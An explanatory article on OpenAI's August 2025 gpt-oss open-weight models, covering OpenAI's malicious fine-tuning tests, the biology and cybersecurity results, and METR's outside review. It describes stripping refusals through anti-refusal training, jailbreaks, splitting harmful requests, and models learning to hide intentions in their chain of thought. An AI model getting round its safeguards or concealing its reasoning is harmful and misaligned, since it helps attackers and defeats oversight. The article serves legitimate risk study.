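# How the AI safety community received OpenAI's gpt-oss open-weight models

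## What OpenAI released in August 2025 and why open weights divided safety researchers

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published two language models that anyone can download and run, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They were its first language models with public weights since GPT-2 in 2019. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to input, so anyone who has the weights has a working copy of the model. AI safety researchers had disagreed since GPT-2 about whether a leading company should publish them. In an unusual step before the release, OpenAI staff trained a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and used the result in deciding whether to publish.

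### The two models

Both are reasoning models, meaning that they write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and both handle only text. Each is a "mixture of experts". Every layer of the network contains many parallel blocks of parameters, the experts, and a small router picks four of them for each token (a word or fragment of a word). Most parameters sit idle at any given moment, which makes the models much cheaper to run than their total size suggests. OpenAI gives these figures in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025):

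| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total parameters | 116.8 billion | 20.9 billion |
| Parameters active per token | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 32 |
| Size of the weights | 60.8 GiB | 12.8 GiB |
| Memory needed | 80 GB, on a single data-centre GPU | 16 GB |

The files are small because OpenAI stored most of the parameters at about four bits each. In *OpenAI’s new open weight (Apache 2) models are really good*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes running the smaller model on his Mac on release day, using about 12 GB of memory. Training the larger model took OpenAI 2.1 million hours of Nvidia H100 time, which Willison estimates would cost between $4.2 million and $23.1 million at rental prices of the day. Anyone can download the trained model for free.

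OpenAI released the models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people use, modify, redistribute and sell them without asking permission. OpenAI also attached a usage policy, though it cannot see what people do with copies on their own hardware.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) claimed that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, achieved "near-parity" with o4-mini, one of the company's closed models, on core reasoning benchmarks. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, support this claim, with 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b and 81.4% for o4-mini. The gap is wider on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where OpenAI reports 16.8% correct for gpt-oss-120b and 23.4% for o4-mini, both without web access. OpenAI attributes the difference to smaller models having less knowledge of the world. In early results quoted by Willison, the benchmarking firm Artificial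 Analysis ranked gpt-oss-120b first among American open-weight models but behind two larger Chinese ones, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B.

### What open weights allow and what they take away

The gpt-oss models are open-weight rather than open-source, despite the "oss" in the name. Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* draws the usual distinction that an open-weight model comes with its trained parameters, while an open-source one also comes with the code, training data and methods. OpenAI did not release its training data, its training code or the base models, which are the versions from before training to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

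Anyone with the weights can run the model without an account and without sending their data to anyone, examine its internal computations as it runs, and train it further on their own data. OpenAI's early partners, including AI Sweden and the telecoms company Orange, were exploring uses such as hosting the models on their own premises for data security.

The developer, for its part, gives up nearly all control after release. The safeguards on ChatGPT agent, a closed OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user, make a useful comparison. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes several layers of protection against biological misuse:

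- A fast classifier checks all traffic for biology. When it finds some, a second model judges whether the user may safely see the answer.
- Automated systems and human reviewers look for people trying to build a biological threat, and OpenAI bans their accounts. In extreme cases it may notify the police.
- A response team patches jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering what it should refuse) as people discover them.

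All of this runs on OpenAI's servers, so a downloaded model has only its own training to refuse. That training was not enough by itself even for ChatGPT agent, which gave safe responses 87.9% of the time on a set of hard prompts from testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. The other layers had to catch the rest, roughly one prompt in eight.

Open weights also let users remove a model's refusals. Refusal is a learned behaviour stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned. During safety training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests. Someone with the weights can continue training and reward it for complying instead. This is called anti-refusal training, and it produces a helpful-only model. OpenAI makes such models for testing and calls the technique "highly effective" in the gpt-oss model card.

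On release day, Nathan Lambert, who works on the open OLMo models, guessed in Interconnects' *gpt-oss* that OpenAI was about to publish a method for stopping people from fine-tuning away the models' safeguards. In its model card, OpenAI instead assumes that determined attackers could remove the refusals, and that it could then neither add protections nor revoke access.

OpenAI also filtered some hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of the models' initial training data. This protection is harder to undo than refusals, because an attacker who removes the refusals would still have to supply the missing knowledge through new training data or by connecting the model to a search engine.

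### The Preparedness Framework and its High level

If refusals offer so little protection, the safety of an open-weight release depends mostly on what the model can do without them. OpenAI's policy for judging this is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of which is dated 15 April 2025. The policy addresses "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three categories of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (an AI system's ability to speed up AI research).

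Each category has two thresholds, High and the more severe Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. This help is compared with what the tools available in 2021, before chatbots of this kind, could provide. The definition does not specify how many novices would have to succeed, so applying it takes judgement. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is High in self-improvement if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. In biology, one way to reach Critical is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat.

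OpenAI may not deploy a High model until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The framework lists three safeguards against malicious users: making the model robust so that they cannot extract the dangerous capability, monitoring use so that OpenAI can stop them in time, and restricting access to people it trusts. Once a model's weights are published, OpenAI can neither monitor its use nor restrict access, and the model's robustness lasts only until somebody retrains it. In practice, OpenAI could hardly release a High model as open weights under its own rules, so the decision on gpt-oss depended on whether the model reached High.

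As an exception, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High system without comparable ones, provided that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, that OpenAI says so publicly, and that its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI did not need this exception for gpt-oss-120b, because the Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model stayed below High in biology and cybersecurity even after OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning.

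The framework calls for OpenAI to fine-tune a model during testing if it plans to publish the weights. It also describes any single round of testing as a lower bound on the capabilities people may later draw out of a model, and commits OpenAI to reassess as techniques improve. If a reassessment raised concerns, OpenAI could add new safeguards to a hosted product, but for gpt-oss it could only issue a warning.

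By then, OpenAI's current products were close to the line. On 17 July 2025, nineteen days before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent and treated it as High in biology. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that this was the first launch OpenAI had treated this way. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. It described the classification as a precaution, reasoning that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" and that several small improvements can add up to cross the line. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without comprehensive mitigations. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5's thinking model, which came out later in August.

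Publishing gpt-oss was consistent with OpenAI's classification of biological risk. The ChatGPT agent system card lists o4-mini, the closest match to gpt-oss-120b, as a model that is not High in biology. But the margin was not large. When OpenAI was uncertain about ChatGPT agent, it switched on the safeguards, which it could not do for a model with downloadable weights.

### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

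OpenAI had hesitated over publishing weights once before. When it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it withheld the full model of 1.5 billion parameters and released a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing as its concerns. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching for misuse at each step. It released a version with 345 million parameters that month and one with 774 million in August. It published the full model a few months later, as planned.

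Part of OpenAI's case for the May release was that many other groups could already train a model as good, an argument that returned in a different form in 2025. Researchers were also divided in 2019. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics in language research had reacted largely negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model, and that some suspected it of seeking media attention. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, defended the decision, arguing that researchers have to consider how people will misuse what they release.

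After GPT-2, OpenAI kept the weights of its language models private and sold access to the models. But it published some other systems, including Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text.

The change came in early 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open model. On Friday 31 January, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether he would consider releasing some model weights. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". He added that not everyone at OpenAI shared the view and that it was not the company's highest priority, a part of the answer that Willison preserves but news reports often cut. Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that there were commercial reasons besides DeepSeek. They said business customers wanted the flexibility of open models, and OpenAI's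 shrinking lead made a fully closed approach harder to justify.

Altman announced the model on 31 March. He promised an evaluation under the Preparedness Framework and, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years*, "extra work given that we know this model will be modified post-release". In June he delayed the release because of "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he delayed it again, this time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. In a post that Gizmodo reproduced, he wrote that once weights are out, "they can’t be pulled back". According to The Decoder (2025), his colleague Aidan Clark explained the high standard for release by saying, "This one can’t be deprecated".

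By August the US government also supported open models in its AI Action Plan, and OpenAI presented its own models as a way to spread "democratic AI rails" built in the United States.

### Irreversible misuse and dependence on closed companies

Many safety researchers object to open weights because a release is permanent, as Altman and Clark described. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can patch it, restrict it or switch it off, but nobody can do this with gpt-oss. One competent person can also remove the model's refusals and post the result for everyone else to download. These researchers therefore think a mistake about capability would do far more harm with open weights than with a hosted product, and that the evidence before release has to be correspondingly better.

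Other researchers, some of them just as worried about AI, argue that without open weights a handful of companies decide who may use and study the most capable systems. An outsider working through a paid interface sees only what the company chooses to show, and loses access when the company retires the model. Researchers who download the weights can keep the model unchanged, so others can repeat their experiments years later. Having the weights also lets researchers trace a behaviour to particular internal computations, which an interface does not. With gpt-oss, outsiders could see the raw chain of thought of an OpenAI reasoning model for the first time. OpenAI had chosen not to train that chain of thought to look acceptable, because its earlier research had found that models trained this way can learn to hide their intentions while still misbehaving. OpenAI hoped that outsiders would use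 it to develop ways of monitoring models for deception and misuse.

Developers can also become dependent on an open model. In his essay for Interconnects, Lambert pointed out that much open development had come to depend on Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, and asked what would happen if Alibaba decided that releasing models no longer served its interests. He welcomed gpt-oss as a second source but had reservations about its value for research. Researchers mostly want small base models of 1 to 7 billion parameters in which every parameter is active, whereas OpenAI had published two large, sparse, compressed models without their base versions. He therefore expected people to keep using Qwen for that kind of work.

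## How OpenAI tested a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss and what it found

Before gpt-oss, companies that published model weights usually estimated the danger by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, argue that this practice has a key flaw because it tests only the model as released. A determined attacker would first retrain the model to stop refusing, or to be better at causing harm, and the refusal rate doesn't measure how capable the model would then be. The researchers therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b the way they thought a very capable attacker would, which they call malicious fine-tuning (MFT), and tested the result.

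The researchers wanted to know how the retrained model compared with existing ones, and how much more capable other people could make it after release. They left the judgment of risk to OpenAI's process under the Preparedness Framework, which is based on test scores, threat models and available safeguards.

The study covers biology and cybersecurity but not AI self-improvement, the framework's remaining category. Wallace and colleagues judged gpt-oss to be far from the High level in self-improvement. They doubted that a little more training would change this, because OpenAI had already trained the model on many software engineering and research problems. OpenAI still ran its self-improvement tests on the released model and on a version without refusals, and its closed models o3 and o4-mini scored highest.

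### The assumed attacker

The attacker in the study is technically skilled, understands machine learning and has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The attacker can also collect specialist data on harmful subjects and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. But they have neither the expertise nor the computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, which is why the release matters to them.

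That budget is large even compared with the cost of the original model. Willison estimates that the larger model's training run cost at least $4.2 million, so a lack of expertise may limit this attacker as much as a lack of money.

The High threshold in biology concerns help to novices, but the attacker in this test is an expert. The test is still relevant to the threshold because novices could download a model that an expert had retrained. Wallace and colleagues also note that assembling some of their training data probably took more expertise than a novice would have, and say this helps them estimate an upper bound on what novices could gain.

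Wallace and colleagues write that such an attacker could give the model anti-refusal training or train it further in a dangerous field. The second need not be malicious, since training a model to be better at ordinary biology or security work may also make it more dangerous.

For both, the researchers continued training a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b with the reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively with reinforcement learning, so the researchers expected gains in specific areas but no dramatic change in general ability. They ran the model at its highest reasoning setting during training and testing.

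The paper only outlines the procedure. Wallace and colleagues considered whether publishing it would help attackers and decided that, at this level of detail, the benefits of openness outweighed the risk. They did not release the retrained weights.

### Removing the refusals

Other researchers had already shown that anyone could train an open-weight model to stop refusing requests by supervised fine-tuning, or training it to imitate example answers. "Uncensored" versions of several open models were available online. Wallace and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for complying.

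This brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0%. After light adjustment of the training settings, the model also kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, so an attacker can remove the refusals without making the model less capable.

The researchers tested this helpful-only version separately from the versions with specialist training. Readers can therefore tell how much of a gain comes from the model no longer refusing and how much comes from new ability.

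### Training for biology

Wallace and colleagues combined web browsing with specialist data to raise the model's biological capability. OpenAI had previously found that browsing substantially improves results on tests of biological risk. The released gpt-oss can already use a browser, but the researchers trained it to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading the results.

The specialist data included public and internal sets of biology questions. Some of the internal material was made with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. The researchers added the anti-refusal data and the browsing data that OpenAI had used to train its Deep Research product.

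In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging protocols, the step-by-step written procedures that scientists follow in a laboratory. To address this weakness, OpenAI also made a dataset by having o3 insert mistakes into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find the mistakes.

### What the biology tests measure

Wallace and colleagues relied on four main tests. Most of the questions are harmless in themselves but measure skills that someone making a biological weapon would also need. The researchers compared the models with experts who had doctorates in relevant fields and, in most of the tests, at least a year of laboratory experience.

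Gryphon Free Response is the most direct of the four tests. It asks for long written answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. A language model grades the answers against detailed rubrics, and OpenAI checked its grading against a biosecurity expert's judgement. The expert baseline is roughly 20%. This is also the only one of the four on which the released gpt-oss often refuses to answer.

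The tacit knowledge test covers the same five stages with multiple-choice questions. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people learn by doing the work or from colleagues and seldom write down. Answering some questions may require tracking down a paper's authors, while only people who have tried the procedure know the answers to others. OpenAI has never published the questions, so they should not be in models' training data. The model card gives baselines of 80% for the experts' consensus (the answer most of them chose) and 63% for an individual expert at the 80th percentile.

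ProtocolQA tests troubleshooting. Each of its 108 questions introduces a serious error into a published protocol, describes what went wrong in the laboratory as a result, and asks how to fix the procedure. FutureHouse, which created the original dataset, wrote the questions as multiple choice. OpenAI made them harder by asking for short written answers, and had 19 scientists take the test for comparison.

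Wallace and colleagues give 54% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but OpenAI's model card describes the same 54% as the consensus score and adds a median of 42%. The difference matters for judging how good a person has to be to score 54%, because a consensus score pools many people's answers rather than picking out one strong individual. It does not change the outcome for gpt-oss, which scored well below even the median.

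For TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark in this study, scientists wrote up procedures that they had used themselves and that could not be found online, then introduced realistic errors, such as a mistake in homogenising tissue. After review, the researchers kept 52 protocols with three questions each. Twelve experts and all the models answered one question per protocol. The expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%.

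ProtocolQA was particularly important to the decision about gpt-oss. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models and one of the study's outside reviewers, pointed out that o3 was already close to High and had beaten the expert baseline on every biology test except ProtocolQA, three of the four. If gpt-oss had beaten the experts on that test too, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the model was below High.

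### Biology results

The table shows how the percentage scores changed as the researchers added each kind of help. Each gpt-oss column includes the changes in the columns to its left. The o3 column shows a version of o3 with browsing and without refusals. The values come from the paper's main chart of biology results and are matched to the models in the order of the chart's legend.

| Test | gpt-oss before MFT | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added | o3 | Expert baseline |
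| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | about 20 |
| Tacit knowledge | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 80 (consensus), 63 (80th percentile) |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 54 (description disputed), 42 (median) |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

The score on Gryphon Free Response changed by far the most, rising from zero to 62.5% after anti-refusal training. The model already contained the knowledge, and the training only stopped it from refusing to answer. Browsing and biology training together added another nine points. The final score is more than three times the expert baseline, which shows that the model can write good answers about the stages of an attack, though not that a reader could carry them out.

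On tacit knowledge, almost all of the improvement came with browsing, and the biology training added only 0.3 points. The final score of 75.7% is above the strong individual expert's score and below the consensus score.

The model's scores on the troubleshooting tests hardly rose. On ProtocolQA it gained 1.7 points, or about two questions out of 108, even though the researchers had made a dataset for this skill. It remained about 14 points below the median expert and 11 points below o3. On TroubleshootingBench it gained 2.7 points but was still almost 11 points below the baseline.

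Wallace and colleagues likewise attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. They also tried spending more computing power on each question by having the model answer it many times and taking the most common answer, but this brought no further gain on tacit knowledge or troubleshooting.

Wallace and colleagues used o3 as their main comparison because OpenAI had already classed it as below High. They also used it to represent what an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. They report that the retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and did worse on everything else. In the model card, however, OpenAI ranks o3 first on all of these tests except Gryphon Free Response, for which it gives no ranking.

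The paper and the model card may differ partly because the paper used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card used the release version. According to a footnote in the paper, this means the numbers are not exactly comparable. But the paper's chart, if the legend order is right, shows o3 ahead by 1.2 points on tacit knowledge, in line with the model card but not with the paper's text. A point in either direction makes little practical difference. On the two troubleshooting tests, o3 is ahead by much more in both the paper and the model card.

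OpenAI also brought in SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, to test the retrained model. Together they ran four automated tests:

- The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers essential knowledge for working with a set of pathogens that experts selected.
- The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on common laboratory methods.
- The Virology Troubleshooting test normally includes images. The researchers used the 101 questions that do not need them, because gpt-oss handles only text.
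- World-class Biology has 70 open questions about knowledge that only a small number of specialists possess.

Wallace and colleagues found that the retrained gpt-oss performed similarly to o3 on average in these automated tests. SecureBio's wider assessment included longer design tasks and manual attempts to get dangerous help from the model. According to OpenAI's summary of that assessment, gpt-oss fell below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". The automated tests consist of separate questions, so a model could match o3 on them and still be less reliable over a long piece of work.

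### Training and testing for cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues used capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises from hacking competitions. Each one hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or behind encryption, and the player has to find a weakness to get it. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges that were at high school or university level or had no assigned level, and gave it a browser and a Linux terminal with common security tools. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and used a separate public benchmark, Cybench, to decide when to stop training.

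The browser made cheating possible, since people often post solutions to competition challenges online. The researchers had o3 list websites with solutions or source code, then blocked those sites. They also blocked pages with the correct flag and, in most cases, pages with the challenge's name. They saw no cheating through the browser.

OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported "pass@12", the chance that a model succeeds at least once in twelve attempts. Training appeared to raise the score on professional challenges slightly, but the difference was within the margin of error. According to OpenAI, the retrained model scored three percentage points below o3. This result and o3's results are below the company's High threshold.

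Wallace and colleagues had no measured human baseline for this test, but they expected a security professional to be able to solve most of the challenges and all of the network exercises, which were the harder half.

These exercises, known as cyber ranges, take place in small emulated networks. A capture-the-flag challenge usually has a single target, but in a cyber range the model has to explore a network, plan, and chain several steps together to reach a goal. The researchers rated four of the five exercises as easy and one as medium difficulty. In the medium one, the model has to move between several machines belonging to an online shop and exploit different weaknesses. All five networks are simpler than a real company's systems.

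The paper and the model card agree that no model, including o3, solved any of the exercises unaided, which is OpenAI's main measure. OpenAI also tested the models with hints, in the form of a rough plan, and with part of the solution code. The two documents conflict again on the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues report that all models scored 0% "unless they were given hints", which implies that some succeeded with them, but OpenAI states in the model card that no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints".

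The zeros are informative because the test was fairly easy. Wallace and colleagues point out that a poor score on these exercises strongly suggests that a model lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks by itself, although a good score would not prove that it had reached High.

### More attempts and other methods

The researchers tried several other ways to improve the model's cybersecurity performance. They trained it on successful solutions by an internal predecessor of o3. They also had it propose several next steps at each point and pick the best. None of these methods raised the score by more than four points or brought it level with o3.

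An attacker can also simply keep trying. To estimate how far this would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores on the professional challenges:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here k is the number of attempts, p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α measures how independent the attempts are. If α is 1, the attempts are fully independent. If it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so extra attempts help less. For example, with a hypothetical success rate of 5% per attempt, an attacker would need about 27 attempts to reach a 75% chance of success if α were 1, but about 730 if it were 0.5.

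According to the fitted curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75%. The researchers call this a naive estimate, and it depends on the curve holding for many more attempts. They think this many attempts may be feasible for a well-funded group working in private, such as one looking for vulnerabilities in open-source code. An attacker trying to break into somebody else's live system would find it hard to stay unnoticed through hundreds of failed attempts.

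### Why the cybersecurity training helped so little

The model's gains in biology had come mainly from losing its refusals and from browsing, but neither helped much in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues found that the original gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to use it 74% of the time, and browsing found information that helped with the task only 4% of the time.

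Most of the failures came from weaknesses that would affect any long task on a computer and had little to do with security knowledge. The model lost time on slow commands, misunderstood the time limits of its tools, and sometimes used the tools incorrectly. It abandoned promising approaches too early, sometimes guessed the answer instead of continuing to work, and used the hints poorly in the network exercises. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on long computer tasks, so the researchers were not surprised that training on a few hundred hacking challenges made little difference.

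This explanation is plausible, but it means that the result depends on how well models handle long tasks in general. Somebody who improved that ability in gpt-oss, for example with better software around the model, could raise its cybersecurity performance without teaching it anything about hacking. OpenAI acknowledges in the model card that the model's cybersecurity scores are probably lower bounds for this kind of reason.

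### The decision that gpt-oss was below High

In the August 2025 version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results had "contributed to our decision to release the model". The abstract for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, no longer mentions the decision and instead says the results led the researchers to believe that the net new harm from the release is "limited". They based that judgement partly on comparisons with other open-weight models, several of which scored close to gpt-oss in biology.

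OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group placed gpt-oss-120b below High in both cybersecurity and biology, based on evidence that was more mixed in biology. In cybersecurity, the model could not complete even an easy network exercise by itself. In biology, the retrained model far exceeded the expert baseline on Gryphon Free Response and beat a strong individual expert on tacit knowledge. The case for a biology rating below High depended largely on troubleshooting. OpenAI also noted that a text-only model is of limited use in laboratory work that depends on seeing what is happening.

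## Outside review of the tests and the praise they earned

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to look for weaknesses in its malicious fine-tuning method: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has co-written several studies of language models exploiting software vulnerabilities. OpenAI didn't have to consult them, because its Preparedness Framework lets its Safety Advisory Group decide whether to seek independent expert opinion. Several safety researchers later praised the process, including some who disliked the release itself.

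### What the reviewers saw

OpenAI sent the reviewers an early draft of the paper, with unpublished details of the training data and test software, and held a one-hour question session with the researchers who wrote it. According to METR, the draft's preliminary results came from o4-mini, a closed model that OpenAI had also maliciously fine-tuned, and the reviewers could read transcripts of that model's test runs. OpenAI then ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, taking the reviewers' recommendations into account. The reviewers could therefore still change the test, which would have been much harder once the results were finished, but they had seen the method applied to o4-mini and not to gpt-oss-120b.

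OpenAI would consider only recommendations for additional evaluations or better elicitation of dangerous capabilities. They had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. That was long enough to build a training dataset or rerun a benchmark, but hardly enough for a laboratory study with human novices.

The reviewers' task did not include judging whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities either, and OpenAI did not ask it to consider people with more resources than the attacker the paper assumes. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. Nobody there would need to intend harm, and the Apache 2.0 licence allows every step.

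### How many recommendations OpenAI adopted

OpenAI reports that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had labelled as highly urgent. METR alone made 17. In its own account, published in October 2025, METR sorted them by type and judged which ones OpenAI had implemented:

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented | Urgent | Urgent and implemented |
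| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

OpenAI took up most of METR's suggestions on elicitation but only two of its six for further evaluations. In some of the urgent items, METR asked for clearer reporting rather than a different experiment. It wanted OpenAI to state what computing power, expertise and data it assumed an attacker would have, and to separate failures caused by refusals from failures of ability.

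As METR understood it, OpenAI considered 9 of METR's 17 recommendations adopted, while METR counts 8. The difference probably comes from METR's urgent request for clear criteria for classing a model as High. OpenAI lists this request as done because it "clarified" the criteria, while METR calls it partly addressed because OpenAI has not published them.

The other totals are harder to reconcile. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made the other five. But OpenAI counted twelve urgent recommendations and METR labelled six of its own as urgent, which would leave six urgent ones from two reviewers who made only five in total. OpenAI may have merged similar suggestions from different reviewers or recorded urgency differently from METR, but neither organisation explains the difference. By either count, OpenAI adopted about half of the recommendations and most of the urgent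 ones.

### Changes to the troubleshooting tests

The recommendations that mattered most concerned ProtocolQA, the troubleshooting test that METR considered especially important to the rating.

METR urged OpenAI to train the model on material more like the test, and credits OpenAI with doing so by adding the dataset of protocols into which o3 had inserted mistakes. Wallace and colleagues say they added it because of their own early experiments, so both the experiments and METR's advice may have played a part. Even with this training, the model finished less than two points above its original score, which weakens the objection that gpt-oss was bad at troubleshooting only because nobody had trained it for the task. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, though, that their training data was small and covered the relevant skills incompletely.

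METR also asked OpenAI to check whether ProtocolQA was reliable. An earlier version had overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI fixed the problems and retested all the models. It also reran o3 with certain websites blocked, because a model with a browser could otherwise look up the original protocols.

OpenAI then added TroubleshootingBench, the test built on unpublished procedures. Models may have seen published protocols during training, so a good score on ProtocolQA could partly reflect memory. But gpt-oss scored badly, which memory cannot explain, so the new test was useful mainly as a second measurement of the same weakness. Both o3 and the retrained gpt-oss fell short of the expert baseline there too, so the case for a rating below High no longer depended on one test with known faults.

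OpenAI also made smaller changes. It replaced an outdated set of virology questions with the current version, had its own researchers check that the training settings gave the best performance, and tried better supporting software for the model in the hacking challenges.

### Three urgent recommendations OpenAI rejected

OpenAI also explained why it rejected three recommendations that reviewers considered urgent. METR says OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent recommendations, so these three probably came from SecureBio or Kang.

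One reviewer wanted OpenAI to run every evaluation with best-of-N scaffolding, which has a model produce several answers or actions and keeps the best. OpenAI replied that it had already run some of these experiments and expected to gain little from rerunning every evaluation this way. Its published results partly support this, since similar methods had helped little in cybersecurity and not at all in biology. But Wallace and colleagues also list best-of-N selection with a language model as judge among the methods that could still raise scores.

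Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds for High, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying that the test measured something its other tests did not and that removing it would leave a major gap. It added that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. The refusal kept a test that favoured a rating below High, but dropping it might not have changed the outcome, because the model scored low on TroubleshootingBench. METR had asked OpenAI to justify including ProtocolQA, so at least two reviewers had doubts about its use.

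The last of the three dealt with attackers who combine models, putting each question to a stronger closed model first and using gpt-oss only when the closed model refuses. The reviewer asked for a combined score to show how much this would help. OpenAI answered that closed models seldom refuse its mostly harmless test questions, so the calculation would show little about real malicious tasks. This objection is reasonable, but the strategy remains unmeasured. OpenAI could have tried the calculation on Gryphon Free Response, the one test that closed models did refuse.

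### How much the review can vouch for

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI did ask it to remove one passage that referred to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI considers the content of such drafts confidential.

A company can reasonably expect this of a reviewer, and METR disclosed the cut. But the missing passage came from METR's discussion of the criteria for High, the subject of the only urgent request that METR thought OpenAI had not fully met. Readers therefore cannot see what changed on that point between the draft and the published paper.

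The review is good evidence that OpenAI fixed most of the urgent problems that experienced evaluators could find from documents and an hour of questions. It is much weaker evidence about whether gpt-oss was below High. OpenAI writes that it engaged the reviewers to "independently review and validate" its methodology, but METR does not claim to have confirmed OpenAI's conclusion about the model. METR would have needed to know the thresholds to do that, and OpenAI did not share them. METR also checked OpenAI's follow-up by reading the published paper, so it relied on the scores OpenAI reported. SecureBio was better placed to judge the model itself because it also tested the retrained gpt-oss.

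Wallace and colleagues later had the paper accepted at ICLR 2026, but peer review there came too late to affect the release.

### What safety researchers praised

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, praised the company for actually fine-tuning the model for its tests, getting useful feedback from outside, and publishing which recommendations it adopted and which it did not. He did not always follow OpenAI's reasoning but thought it was "great they share info". His praise was for how OpenAI ran and reported the tests, and it does not imply that the model was safe to release.

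In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Adler's posts and one by David Manheim, who works on AI policy and catastrophic risk. Manheim is "not a fan" of publishing the weights of frontier models, but thought OpenAI had done it "as responsibly as possible; a very low bar". He reasoned that gpt-oss was unlikely to be more useful to an attacker than existing unmonitored models, which he thought could already enable bioterrorism.

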